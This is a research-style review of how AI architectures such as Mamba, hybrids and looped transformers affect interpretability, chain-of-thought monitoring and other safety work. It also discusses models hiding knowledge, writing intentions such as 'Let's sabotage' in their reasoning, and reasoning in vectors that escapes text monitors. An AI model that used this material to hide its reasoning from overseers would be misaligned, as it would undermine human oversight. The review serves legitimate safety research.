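These experiments are good evidence that AI can speed up the refinement of a known family of designs, but much weaker evidence that it could find a new family. Liu and colleagues started from a strong design that people had made and allowed changes only to the recurrent mixer, keeping the depth, width and position-wise layers fixed. They also rejected any design whose training steps took at least 1.2 times as long as the baseline's. That rule is sensible for a practical search, but it subjects new designs to the hardware lottery. The small scale is another problem, because a design that is better only in large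 models could lose at 150 million parameters and never be tested at a larger size.

Broader evidence also suggests that AI speeds up AI research. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) discusses findings by METR, which evaluates AI models and their risks. He concludes that extra AI labour has already made research about twice as fast without running short of compute for experiments. At that rate, a search that would otherwise take two years would take one. Davidson warns that compute could still become a bottleneck later, and that the speed-up does not show how much progress depends on ever larger training runs.

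### A slow period in OpenAI's pretraining

OpenAI's pretraining losses offer a partial test of what happens when one source of progress slows. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which appeared almost three years later. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was an exception. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's other progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

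Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Models therefore became more capable during three years in which loss improved little. The delay formula counts only loss, so it can exaggerate the practical delay.

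The comparison is limited because OpenAI still had a strong transformer to train further, while a developer that lost access to an architecture might have only a weak substitute. Forethought notes that reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, since otherwise there is nothing to reward. A substitute would have to reach that level before reinforcement learning could improve it.

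Cotra and Denain, writing for METR with Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to the loss figures for OpenAI's models and found a break in February 2026, after which loss fell 7.1 times as fast. If compute had grown at a steady rate and nothing else had changed, an ordinary scaling law would predict smaller improvements each year. One possible explanation is that AI-run research had begun to produce better architectures or training methods.

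gw offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company may have solved its pretraining problems, applied the ideas that its human researchers had accumulated, and then used computing power that had been waiting for a larger run. gw presents this as the explanation that others should have to beat, without claiming that it is certainly right.

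If this explanation is correct, the episode resembles the earlier example in which compute keeps growing while researchers look for a substitute. After a long delay, the company catches up quickly and ends up roughly where steady progress would have taken it.

OpenAI has published little about what caused the change. Pachocki writes that even the loss figures give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. The measurements are imperfect because the test text came from OpenAI's own code and, as Mowshowitz notes, there was not much of it. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape could be a measurement artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts this. Kaplan (2026) replied to OpenAI in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time.

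Neither curve separates the effects of architecture, data, compute and AI-run research. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. Such a burst would shorten the search for a substitute architecture, but the acceleration in 2026 is not yet good evidence that the burst has begun.

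## Which interpretability methods carry over to other architectures

If a developer with working code can replace most attention layers in about a year, interpretability research on transformers may have to adapt just as quickly. This research tries to explain how a network's internal processes produce its output. Safety researchers hope to use it to detect deception and other problems that behavioural tests miss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that researchers developed most current methods on transformers and lists transfer to other designs as an open problem.

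It helps to distinguish methods from findings and trained tools. A method is a procedure, such as fitting a classifier to a network's internal vectors. A finding is a claim about how networks compute, for example that they recall facts in their middle layers. A trained tool is the result of applying a method to one model, such as a classifier fitted to that model's vectors.

Several interpretability methods are older than the transformer. Elman analysed the internal states of a recurrent network in 1991 as it read sentences word by word. In 2015 and 2016, researchers found single neurons in recurrent networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. Zeiler and Fergus (2014) showed that early layers of a convolutional network detect edges and later layers detect more complex patterns. Olah and colleagues began the study of circuits in 2020 with InceptionV1, another convolutional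 network. A circuit is a group of connected features that together carry out one computation.

Researchers then adapted these ideas to attention in transformers. Barez and colleagues warn that the adapted versions do not apply directly to convolutional networks, and that large-scale studies of modern convolutional networks are still rare.

### What each method needs from a network

Activations are the values that each layer passes to the next. Transformers, recurrent networks and hybrids all have them, so a method that needs only activations has a good chance of working on all three.

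| Method | What it does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Reads a property, such as whether a statement is true, from an activation | Activations |
| Steering vector | Adds a fixed vector to activations to push the output towards some behaviour | Activations |
| Tuned lens | Turns an activation from a middle layer into a next-token prediction | Activations |
| Sparse autoencoder | Rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features | Activations |
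| Activation patching | Copies an activation from one run of the model into another to see whether the output changes | Activations, and parts that can be swapped |
| Attention-pattern analysis | Examines how much weight each position gives to the others | Attention |
| State analysis | Follows what a recurrent layer writes to its memory and reads from it | A recurrent state |

### Steering, lenses and probes in Mamba and RWKV

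*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) was an early broad test of three interpretability methods developed for transformers on the recurrent designs Mamba and RWKV.

To make a steering vector, the researchers took pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the answer showed a certain behaviour, such as making things up or resisting shutdown. They averaged the activations for each kind of answer, then subtracted the average without the behaviour from the average with it. Adding the result to the model's activations should make the behaviour more likely, and subtracting it should make the behaviour less likely.

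Steering worked on the recurrent models, but its effects were moderate. It changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba, which has 2.8 billion parameters, and by at most 0.2 in BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. It had almost no effect on sycophancy or refusal in either model. At seven billion parameters, steering affected some behaviours less in RWKV, a recurrent model, than in Llama 2, a transformer, but its effects were more consistent across RWKV's layers.

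The logit lens applies a model's final output step directly to the activation h at a middle layer. This often gives poor predictions because the middle layers use a slightly different format from the last one. The tuned lens corrects for this by replacing h with Ah + b before the output step, with A and b fitted separately for each layer. In three sizes of Mamba and one of RWKV, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth, as they do in transformers.

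The third experiment tested whether probes could find knowledge that a model was hiding. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba to answer questions correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and wrongly when it mentioned Bob. They trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob. The probes still scored above 70% at picking out the correct answer, on a measure where guessing gives 50%. BTLM gave similar results.

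All three methods therefore carried over without major changes, although Paulo and colleagues had to fit new steering vectors, corrections and probes for each model. The models were also small by current standards, and the hidden knowledge was a lie the researchers had trained in, which may be easier to find than one a model develops by itself.

### Locating and editing facts

Activation patching can show where a model recalls a fact. In Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, the procedure has three runs:

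1. The model reads "Michael Jordan professionally played", and the researchers save its activations.
2. The model reads the same prompt with Pelé in place of Jordan, so "soccer" becomes the likely answer.
3. The model reads the Pelé prompt again, but with one saved activation from the Jordan run copied in.

If p is the probability of "basketball" in each run, the effect of the copied activation is

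effect = (p₃ − p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)

For instance, if the probability is 0.80 in the first run, 0.05 in the second and 0.50 in the third, the effect is (0.50 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 0.6, which means that copying the activation restored 60% of the probability lost by changing the name.

Sen Sharma and colleagues did this for 400 facts in Mamba and in Pythia, a transformer, each with 2.8 billion parameters. In Mamba, activations had strong effects at the last token of the subject's name in the early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in later layers. Earlier work had found the same pattern in transformers, so both the method and the finding carried over in this case.

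The match was less exact for individual components. In a transformer, the position-wise layers matter mainly at the subject's name, which suggests they retrieve the fact. Mamba has no separate position-wise layers, and Sen Sharma and colleagues found no other component that specialised in this way.

Sen Sharma and colleagues also tried ROME, which changes a fact in a model by slightly adjusting one matrix. For example, it can make a model complete "Emmanuel Macron is the President of" with "England". A good edit also works on reworded prompts and doesn't change what the model says about other presidents. In transformers, ROME edits a matrix in a position-wise layer, which Mamba lacks, so they tried three other matrices. Editing any of the three worked well in a range of early to middle layers, but in the earliest layers, edits to one of them generalised poorly to reworded prompts.

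### Explanations that refer to attention heads

Many of the best-known findings about transformers describe what particular attention heads do. For example, an induction circuit completes repeated patterns, so after "Ana Silva … Ana", it predicts "Silva". *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) explains that the circuit combines two attention heads. The first head records at each position which token came before it, so the position of "Silva" includes the information that "Ana" preceded it. When "Ana" appears again, the second head uses this information to locate "Silva" and copy it.

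A recurrent network has no attention heads, but it can still complete the pattern. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) found a circuit in Mamba with a structure much like the transformer's, apart from one difference it calls "off-by-one". Mamba often writes information about a token into its state one position late, because a short convolution mixes neighbouring tokens before the state update. Information about "Ana" may therefore enter the state at "Silva", and a researcher who looked for it at "Ana" would be looking in the wrong place.

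Another well-studied circuit identifies the indirect object of a sentence. In "When Ana and Ben went to the shop, Ana gave a plate to", the next word should be "Ben", the name that occurs only once. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) describes how transformers do this. At the word "to", attention heads called "name movers" give the most weight to the earlier name that has not been repeated, and copy it. The circuit originally analysed, in the small transformer GPT-2, has 26 heads that play seven different roles.

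Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, looked for a counterpart to the transformer circuit for this task in a Mamba model with 370 million parameters. The model gets about 96% of the task's sentences right. They adapted an automatic search that estimates how much each connection in the network contributes to the answer, found a circuit, and partly worked out how it operates. They conclude that circuit methods work well on Mamba, but they call the evidence initial, and it comes from one task and a small model.

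These results show that methods for finding a circuit can carry over even when the explanation has to change. Methods that act directly on attention weights are the exception. In a transformer, a researcher can stop one position from attending to another by setting a single weight to zero. Mamba has no such weight because its state blends all earlier tokens, and Sen Sharma and colleagues report that this type of intervention was harder to transfer.

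### Following information through a recurrent state

Some methods depend on the exact operations inside a layer, so a new kind of layer needs new mathematics. Relevance propagation, for example, divides the score of an output, such as "negative review", among the words of the input. It works backwards from the output and gives each unit a share of the score, and the shares must add up to the same total at every layer.

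Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) found in *MambaLRP* that Mamba's activation function, state update and gate all break this rule. The gate, for example, multiplies two numbers, say 3 and 2, to get 6. A basic version of the method multiplies each input by how strongly the output depends on it, which credits the 3 with 3 × 2 = 6 and the 2 with 2 × 3 = 6, for a total of 12 instead of 6. The repair treats half of the product as a constant, so each number gets 3 and the total is 6 again. For the state update, the repair treats the input-dependent rates of forgetting and writing as constants.

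The repairs largely restored the correct total in a Mamba language model and a Mamba-based image model. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues report that their version gave more faithful explanations than the unmodified method and several alternatives, in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The principle behind relevance propagation carried over to Mamba, but the method needed new rules to give usable results.

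The recurrent state also allows interventions that a pure transformer does not. Paulo and colleagues made a steering vector from the states of an RWKV model after the instructions "Use French" and "Write in English". They added it once, just before the model's reply, and the model told a story in French. Steering both the state and the activations worked slightly better than steering either alone, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two, probably because changing the activations already changes the state.

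A sparse autoencoder for Gated DeltaNet's state needs a different design. An ordinary one learns vectors as features, but each write to the state is a 128 × 128 matrix, the product of a key and a value. A list of 16,384 arbitrary numbers could fill that matrix, but it usually would not be the product of one key and one value, so it could not replace a single write. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) solves this by making each feature the product of two vectors of length 128, which takes only 256 numbers.

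Young tested the features on a hybrid, Qwen3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters, by replacing one of the model's writes with the matching feature. In 92.4% of cases, this kept the model's predictions closer to normal than deleting the write did. The figure was 88.1% for a small Mamba-2 model. But beating deletion is a fairly weak test, and with the same training recipe, results were at chance on Qwen3.5 with four billion parameters. Tools for reading recurrent state therefore exist, but they are less mature than those for activations.

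### Why a tool has to be rebuilt when the method transfers

Qwen3 is a family of transformers, and Qwen3.5 is its hybrid successor. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on both with the same basic recipe. Each autoencoder learns to rebuild an activation from its 50 or 100 strongest features. In one example, a Qwen3 model mixed Chinese into an English answer. A feature for Chinese text was strongly active, and suppressing it removed the Chinese.

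The recipe worked for both families, but the team trained separate autoencoders for every layer of every model. The seven models have 272 layers in total, and the team trained two versions for each layer, or 544 autoencoders. The eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 and the nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 both have activations of 4,096 numbers and autoencoders of the same size, so one model's autoencoder would run on the other without an error, but the results would be meaningless.

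This is because training does not fix which direction in the activations represents which concept. Barez and colleagues point out that rotating all these vectors and adjusting the surrounding parameters to match would leave the model's computation unchanged. Suppose that in one model the direction (1, 0) means "French" and (0, 1) means "computer code", while in another model "French" is (0.6, 0.8). A tool fitted to the first model would measure the second model's "French" direction as 0.6 French and 0.8 code.

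The same problem arises without a change of architecture, because a developer who trains a new transformer also has to train new autoencoders for it. Young found that even on a single model, fewer than 1% of individual features matched closely between autoencoders trained from different random starting points. Developers routinely replace trained tools for each new model, so having to replace them is a weak argument that a change of architecture would be especially harmful, and losing a method or a finding would matter more.

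### Do different architectures learn the same features?

Wang and colleagues measured how well features match between architectures. They trained autoencoders on every layer of a 130-million-parameter Mamba model and a 160-million-parameter Pythia transformer, both of which had been trained on the same text. They then ran a million tokens through both models and, for each Pythia feature, found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly. A correlation of 1 means the two always rise and fall together.

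| What Pythia's features were matched with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.74 |
| Another Pythia model trained from a different random start | 0.76 |
| Another set of autoencoders on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |

The similarity between Pythia's features and Mamba's was only 0.02 lower than the similarity between Pythia's features and those of a second Pythia model. Matching individual neurons instead of features gave almost no similarity. Matched features appeared at similar relative depths, so a feature in layer 6 of Pythia's 12 layers usually matched one near layer 12 of Mamba's 24.

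Mamba has twice as many layers, so each Pythia feature had about twice as many candidates to match, which may slightly inflate the Mamba average. The best matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single word, number or punctuation mark. More complex features, which are likely to matter more for safety, usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Part of this gap between simple and complex features also appeared between the two Pythia models, so architecture does not explain all of it.

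*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, 2026) also found no systematic divergence between a small Mamba and a small Pythia. But Mamba tended to combine unrelated formatting oddities into a single feature, while Pythia kept them separate. If larger recurrent models do the same, their features could be harder to interpret.

### What researchers have found in hybrid models

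Hybrids are now the more important test, because developers use them at large scale. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) tested an early idea that each kind of layer has its own job, with attention layers doing all the retrieving and recurrent layers none. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) partly supports this idea. It reports that in Qwen3.5, removing attention does more harm to answering questions from a text, and removing the recurrent layers does more harm to predicting the text.

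Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues separated the two memories more precisely in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026). They let hybrid models with three and four billion parameters read some text, then kept either the attention cache or the recurrent state and reset the other. The models kept 64% to 98% of their accuracy at looking up items with only the attention cache, but got none right with only the recurrent state.

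The result was the opposite when models had to follow an instruction about which language to use. They kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy with only the recurrent state and about 1% with only the attention cache. With only the attention cache, a model told to answer in French could still name French as the required language, but it replied in English. Resetting a memory puts a model in an unusual condition, so Afendulev and colleagues also combined the attention cache from one text with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the model gave the fact from one text in the language requested in the other. A monitor that examined only attention could therefore detect an instruction without detecting whether the model would follow it.

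Recurrent layers also take part in retrieval. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) tested hybrids by giving them a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asking for the value paired with one item. In the nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, a block of three recurrent layers prepares the query that the next attention layer uses for the lookup. When the researchers copied this block's output from a prompt about one item into a prompt about another, the model answered the wrong question in 97% to 99% of cases. Removing the block barely affected the model's answers, because later attention layers made up for the loss. Testing by removal alone could therefore have made the block seem unimportant.

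Zeng and colleagues then moved this block from Qwen3.5 to Granite 4.0, whose recurrent layers are Mamba-2. They replaced Granite's blocks with Qwen's and fitted only a linear map to translate between the two models' activations. Accuracy was 92% for a pair of small models and 94% for a larger pair, compared with 1% or less when the block was missing. In the other direction, the larger pair reached only 46%, compared with 75% for the intact model. So a trained part can sometimes work in another architecture if its inputs and outputs are translated, but the experiment tested a single simple task and does not show that a probe for deception would still work if transferred the same way.

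*The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) studied questions that take two steps. If the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, a model has to find Alice before it can find the ball. The study patched activations in twelve models, including both transformers and hybrids, and found that attention turned the intermediate answer ("Alice") into the final one ("garden") in every model. In hybrids that alternate attention and recurrent layers, the recurrent layers carried "Alice" forward until an attention layer could use it.

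But in four of seven hybrids, recurrent layers after the last attention layer could also retrieve a fact. Writing a different fact into their memory multiplied the odds that the model would answer with that fact by 1.3 to 2.7. An increase of 2.7 times would raise a probability of 10% to about 23%. Afendulev and colleagues had found no retrieval through the recurrent state, although they used different models and a harsher intervention. Kale and colleagues could not predict from a hybrid's architecture or training whether it would have this ability, so a finding about one hybrid may not hold for another.

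Findings can also change with model size. In Qwen3.5 models with up to nine billion parameters, Zeng and colleagues could redirect the answer by changing a single block. In models with 27 and 35 billion parameters, they had to change several blocks together. The largest of these has about one-eightieth as many parameters as *Kimi K3*. There appears to be no published test of the tuned lens, hidden-knowledge probes or circuit searches on a hybrid close to K3's size.

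### Changes outside the sequence mixer

A model that keeps attention can still be harder to analyse, and Barez and colleagues give mixtures of experts as an example. If a researcher patches an activation, later layers may send the token to different experts. The output then changes partly because of the patched information and partly because of the new route, and the two effects are difficult to separate.

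Many interpretability methods judge an intervention by its effect on the next token, such as a "yes" or "no" to a harmful request. A text diffusion model fills in several positions at once, so there may be no single next token to measure. Changing how a model is trained and generates text can disrupt these methods more than replacing attention with recurrence.

### Using findings about a transformer to design a hybrid

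In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used interpretability to decide which parts of a transformer to keep. They started with the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 and gave it pairs of prompts that differed in one detail that changed the correct answer. For each attention head, they replaced its output on the original prompt with its output on the altered one. If the model's preference for the correct answer fell sharply, the head was important for retrieval.

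Only a few heads in each layer mattered much, so Tan and colleagues kept full attention for those and replaced the rest with Gated DeltaNet. Each layer of the hybrid contains both kinds of head, and because their outputs differ in scale, the model adjusts them before combining them. The team then trained the hybrid on 15 billion tokens in all, to imitate the original transformer and to handle longer texts.

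HydraHead, with seven recurrent heads for every attention head, handled long texts about as well as a hybrid with three recurrent layers for every attention layer. Choosing the heads carefully roughly halved the amount of attention needed. A finding about a transformer remained useful after most of its attention was removed, partly because the hybrid inherited the transformer's parameters. The experiment does not show whether the same heads would matter in a hybrid trained from scratch.

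### The convergence hypothesis

If all good networks end up representing the world in the same way, findings should carry over between architectures almost automatically. Huh and colleagues proposed a version of this premise in 2024, called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarises it as the claim that networks represent the underlying structure of the world more and more similarly as they grow and improve, whatever their architecture or type of data.

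To test this, Huh and colleagues compared which items each network places close together. Suppose an image model puts a photograph of a harbour near photographs of a beach and a ship. If a language model puts the harbour's caption near the captions of the same beach and ship, the two networks are aligned on that item. This comparison doesn't require translating one network's activations into the other's. Huh and colleagues reported that better language models were more closely aligned with image models.

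Critics question both whether the trend holds and how far it goes. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) objects that the original datasets were small and matched each image with exactly one caption, and finds that the trend weakens for newer language models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) replies that the trend continues if the captions are clean and informative enough. But it also finds that an image model and a language model are much less alike than two models trained on the same kind of data. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that no linear map can align existing image and language representations, and that larger models will not fix this because the mismatch comes from the data.

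Most of this dispute is about comparing images with text, which is a harder test than comparing two architectures trained on the same text. Wang and colleagues' matched features and the linear maps between Qwen3.5 and Granite are more direct evidence about architecture. Both are fairly encouraging, but they come from small models and simple tasks.

Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak form of the hypothesis, in which networks learn similar algorithms, from a strong form, in which they also learn the same internal representations. They consider the weak form better supported. If only the weak form is true, a researcher studying a new architecture can expect to find something like an induction circuit, but will still have to locate it and build new tools to interpret it.

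## Which safety work depends on how a model is built and trained

Interpretability tools have to fit a network's internals, so researchers must adapt many of them when the architecture changes. Other safety work uses only a model's inputs and outputs, and most of it should carry over. The main exception is monitoring the reasoning that a model writes down before it answers, because how much that text reveals depends on the architecture.

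| Safety work | Main assumption | Would replacing most attention layers break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | The model acts in tests much as it will in use | No |
| Training on preferences or written principles | Rewards and examples can shape the model's answers | Probably not |
| Probes and circuit analysis | Researchers can work out what internal vectors and components do | Partly |
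| Reading written reasoning | Long reasoning has to pass through text that people can understand | Probably not, but other changes could |

### Tests and training that treat the network as a black box

A behavioural test gives a model a prompt, such as a request for help with a crime, and scores the answer. The test does not examine attention or recurrent states, so it works on any model that reads and writes text.

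Training on preferences changes the model's parameters but requires little knowledge of its design. In one common form, people choose the better of two answers, and training makes that answer more probable relative to the other. Training on written principles is similar, except that a model judges the answers using a list of rules. The preference method needs the probability of a whole answer. For a model that writes one token at a time, this is the product of the token probabilities, whether the model uses attention or recurrence. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, for example, have a joint probability of 0.36. A masked diffusion model fills in tokens in varying orders, so developers have to estimate the probability instead. Changing how a model generates text can therefore disturb this training more than changing its sequence mixer.

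Developers of hybrids mostly reuse existing training methods. Ai2 gave Olmo Hybrid much the same post-training as Olmo 3, with mixed results, and Moonshot's reinforcement learning worked at least as well on Kimi Linear as on a matching full-attention model. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Loopie, a less conventional transformer that runs every layer twice. Its developers trained it with the usual loss on two trillion tokens of example answers, an unusually large amount, and then used reinforcement learning on mathematics.

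These results mostly concern knowledge and reasoning. They make it likely that the same methods can teach a hybrid to refuse dangerous requests or admit uncertainty, but the evidence is only indirect. Developers also have to repeat the training for every new model, because only the procedure carries over.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on interviews with 25 experts. It concludes that current oversight methods largely work but rely on properties that future systems may lack, such as reasoning in text.

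### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

Many recent models write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps in ordinary language, before they act or answer. A second program can read these steps and flag signs of misconduct. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) note in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that misbehaving models have often written their intentions openly in these steps, with phrases such as "Let's sabotage".

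The reason to expect useful information in this text comes from how a transformer moves information:

1. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, say 60, one after another.
2. Attention in one layer reads only what the layer below produced, at the current position and earlier ones. Information can move up through the layers or forward to later positions, but never from a higher layer to a lower one.
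3. However long the text is, no path from the prompt to the next prediction passes through more than 60 layers.
4. The model then chooses a token, which enters the bottom layer at the next step. This is the only way for a result from the top layer to reach the bottom one.

Suppose a puzzle has a chain of 150 boxes, each containing the number of the next box to open, and following each link takes one layer, with no shortcut. A 60-layer model can follow 60 links before it has to write down the number of the box it has reached. It can then follow 60 more, write another number, and then follow the rest. A reader would see two intermediate results. Real reasoning steps usually take more than one layer, so a model has to write more often.

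The text must also be understandable, which depends on the training data, not the architecture. Korbak and colleagues expect it to be understandable because pretraining on human writing teaches models to use words roughly as people do. They warn that heavy reinforcement learning could make it less so, since training that rewards only correct answers does nothing to keep a model's reasoning readable.

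The argument applies only to reasoning too long for a single pass through the layers. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured what 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, could do without writing out their reasoning. GPT-5.5 had a 50% success rate on questions that take people about three minutes, and the question length at which models reached that rate had doubled roughly every year since 2019. Models can therefore do a growing range of tasks without written reasoning, even if no new kind of architecture is introduced.

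### Recurrence in depth and latent reasoning

A looped transformer, also known as a recurrent-depth model, runs some of its layers several times before it writes each token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained one with 3.5 billion parameters and only eight stored layers. Two layers (P) process the input x, a block of four (R) repeats r times, and two more (C) produce the prediction:

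- e = P(x)
- sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i from 1 to r
- prediction = C(sᵣ)

The initial state s₀ is random, and the block receives e again on every pass so that the input is not lost. With 32 loops, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The number of loops varied at random during training, so users can choose it after training.

Extra loops helped most on harder tasks. Accuracy on difficult science questions rose from 23% with four loops to 38% with 32, while accuracy on simpler ones levelled off at about 94% after 16 loops. On school mathematics problems, the model solved none with one loop and about 42% with 32. The model could write out its steps in both cases, so looping added to written reasoning rather than replacing it.

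Full latent reasoning removes the need for text between steps. Coconut, a modified GPT-2 described in Quanta Magazine (2025), feeds the vector from its top layer straight back into the bottom layer instead of converting it to a word. That conversion can lose information, since a token carries about 16 bits and a vector of 4,096 numbers at 16-bit precision can hold 65,536. The blog post *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* lists this loss among the reasons to expect developers to adopt "neuralese", or reasoning in vectors. One reason it gives against the switch is that reasoning in ordinary language may already work so well that training an alternative to match it would take a lot of effort.

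Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to measure how much serial computation a model can do without writing. It counts the longest chain of elementary operations between one piece of text and the next. For an ordinary transformer, this is roughly

layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ text length⌉ + 17)

where width is the length of the vector at each position and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The logarithms appear because adding n numbers in pairs takes about log₂ n rounds. With 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, the formula gives 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160.

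| How the 60 layers are used | Longest unwritten chain |
|---|---|
| Once per token, with any amount of written reasoning | 5,160 |
| Twice per token | 10,320 |
| For 1,000 latent steps in a row | 5,160,000 |

Redwood Research found no open model that reasons in writing and scores above 17,000. This example stays within that range with two loops but exceeds it hundreds of times over with 1,000 latent steps. The measure covers only what the architecture allows, so a model with a low score could still write reasoning that nobody can follow.

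### Why recurrence over the input is different

Mamba also carries numbers from one position to the next without writing them out as tokens, but each layer passes its state only to the same layer at the next position. A result from the top layer can therefore return to the bottom layer only through a token. A parallel scan can combine 4,096 of Mamba's linear state updates in 12 rounds, so these updates add little serial depth.

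In an original LSTM, by contrast, the steps can't be merged, so the chain of serial steps it runs without writing them out grows with the text. The change that let recurrent networks train in parallel therefore also limited how much serial reasoning they could do without writing it out.

The delta-rule layers in current hybrids fall between these two cases. They can track changes that Mamba cannot. Redwood Research calculates that Kimi K3 has significantly more unwritten depth per layer than a standard transformer, which it considers somewhat concerning for monitoring. But the increase is small compared with what latent reasoning would allow.

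A model can keep attention and still do long chains of reasoning that it never writes out. *The Recurrent Transformer* (Oncescu, Morwani and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that uses attention throughout, but each layer computes the key and value for each position from its output, rather than from its input as in an ordinary transformer. Later positions can therefore build on work that the same layer has already finished, and the longest unwritten chain can grow with every token. This allows longer unwritten reasoning than Mamba does. At 300 million parameters, a six-layer version reached a loss of 2.860 on web text, against 2.892 for an ordinary transformer with 24 layers.

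### How much looping saves

Developers will be more tempted to use these designs if they save compute. Geiping and colleagues' model beat a version without loops trained on the same 180 billion tokens, but it used far more arithmetic per token. Its training compute was close to that of an ordinary transformer with 32 billion parameters. A fair test has to give both models the same amount of compute.

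On that test, early results were poor. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) found that running a block r times was equivalent to having about r^0.46 separate blocks, so four loops were equivalent to only 1.9 blocks. A model with 410 million parameters and four loops predicted text as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as one with a billion.

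Later designs did better. Gao and colleagues repeated each layer immediately instead of repeating the whole stack. Their 20-billion-parameter Loopie overtook an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model after about 600 billion training tokens. They matched the two models by training time, not FLOP. Loopie did roughly 42% more arithmetic in the same time because it needed less memory, which let the chips work more efficiently.

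In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) increased the number of loops during training. At 10²⁰ FLOP, a standard transformer needed 1.36 times as much compute to match the result. But most of this gain came from a small component that rescales the vectors between loops and adds back an earlier result. Adding that component to a transformer without loops gave a 1.25-fold gain, which leaves about 9% for looping and growth. Raschka describes another study, *SMELT*, that estimates savings of 6.8% to 18% for looped mixture-of-experts models.

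These savings are useful but modest, and they come from only a few loops. According to *Truncate or Not?* (2026), looped mixture-of-experts models commonly use just two.

*Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests a design that matters more for monitoring. It passes the top-layer vector from each token to the next and adds one unwritten "thought" step after every token. The model still writes ordinary text, but its chain of unwritten steps continues from one token to the next. At equal training compute, the design's disadvantage against an ordinary transformer with twice as many layers shrank from 0.014 to 0.001 bits per byte, and the design used about 46% fewer parameters. Like an LSTM, it can't be computed exactly for all tokens at once, so Huang and colleagues trained it with several approximate passes over the whole text. Their baseline models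 had no more than 1.3 billion parameters, so the result may not hold at the size of commercial models.

### The dispute over Astra

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI's Astra used recurrent depth. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, as saying that if true, this might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026), several experts said they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might copy the technique and extend it until models no longer reasoned in text at all.

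OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki wrote that the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka notes that this would fit either a stack of layers that runs twice or a larger number of ordinary layers.

Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models, but the cause is unclear. Redwood Research calls the decline substantial and thinks greater depth may have contributed. Raschka calls it a slight regression, associated mostly with shorter and less informative reasoning. He notes that stronger models generally need fewer words for the same task. Pachocki also expects monitoring to become harder, but for reasons that don't depend on architecture.

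Training may partly fix the problem if architecture is only one of its causes. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training models specifically to make their behaviour easier to predict from their written reasoning worked in several settings. Researchers don't yet know how well the improvement survives further training. The method also depends on models continuing to put useful information into text, which latent reasoning would make less necessary.

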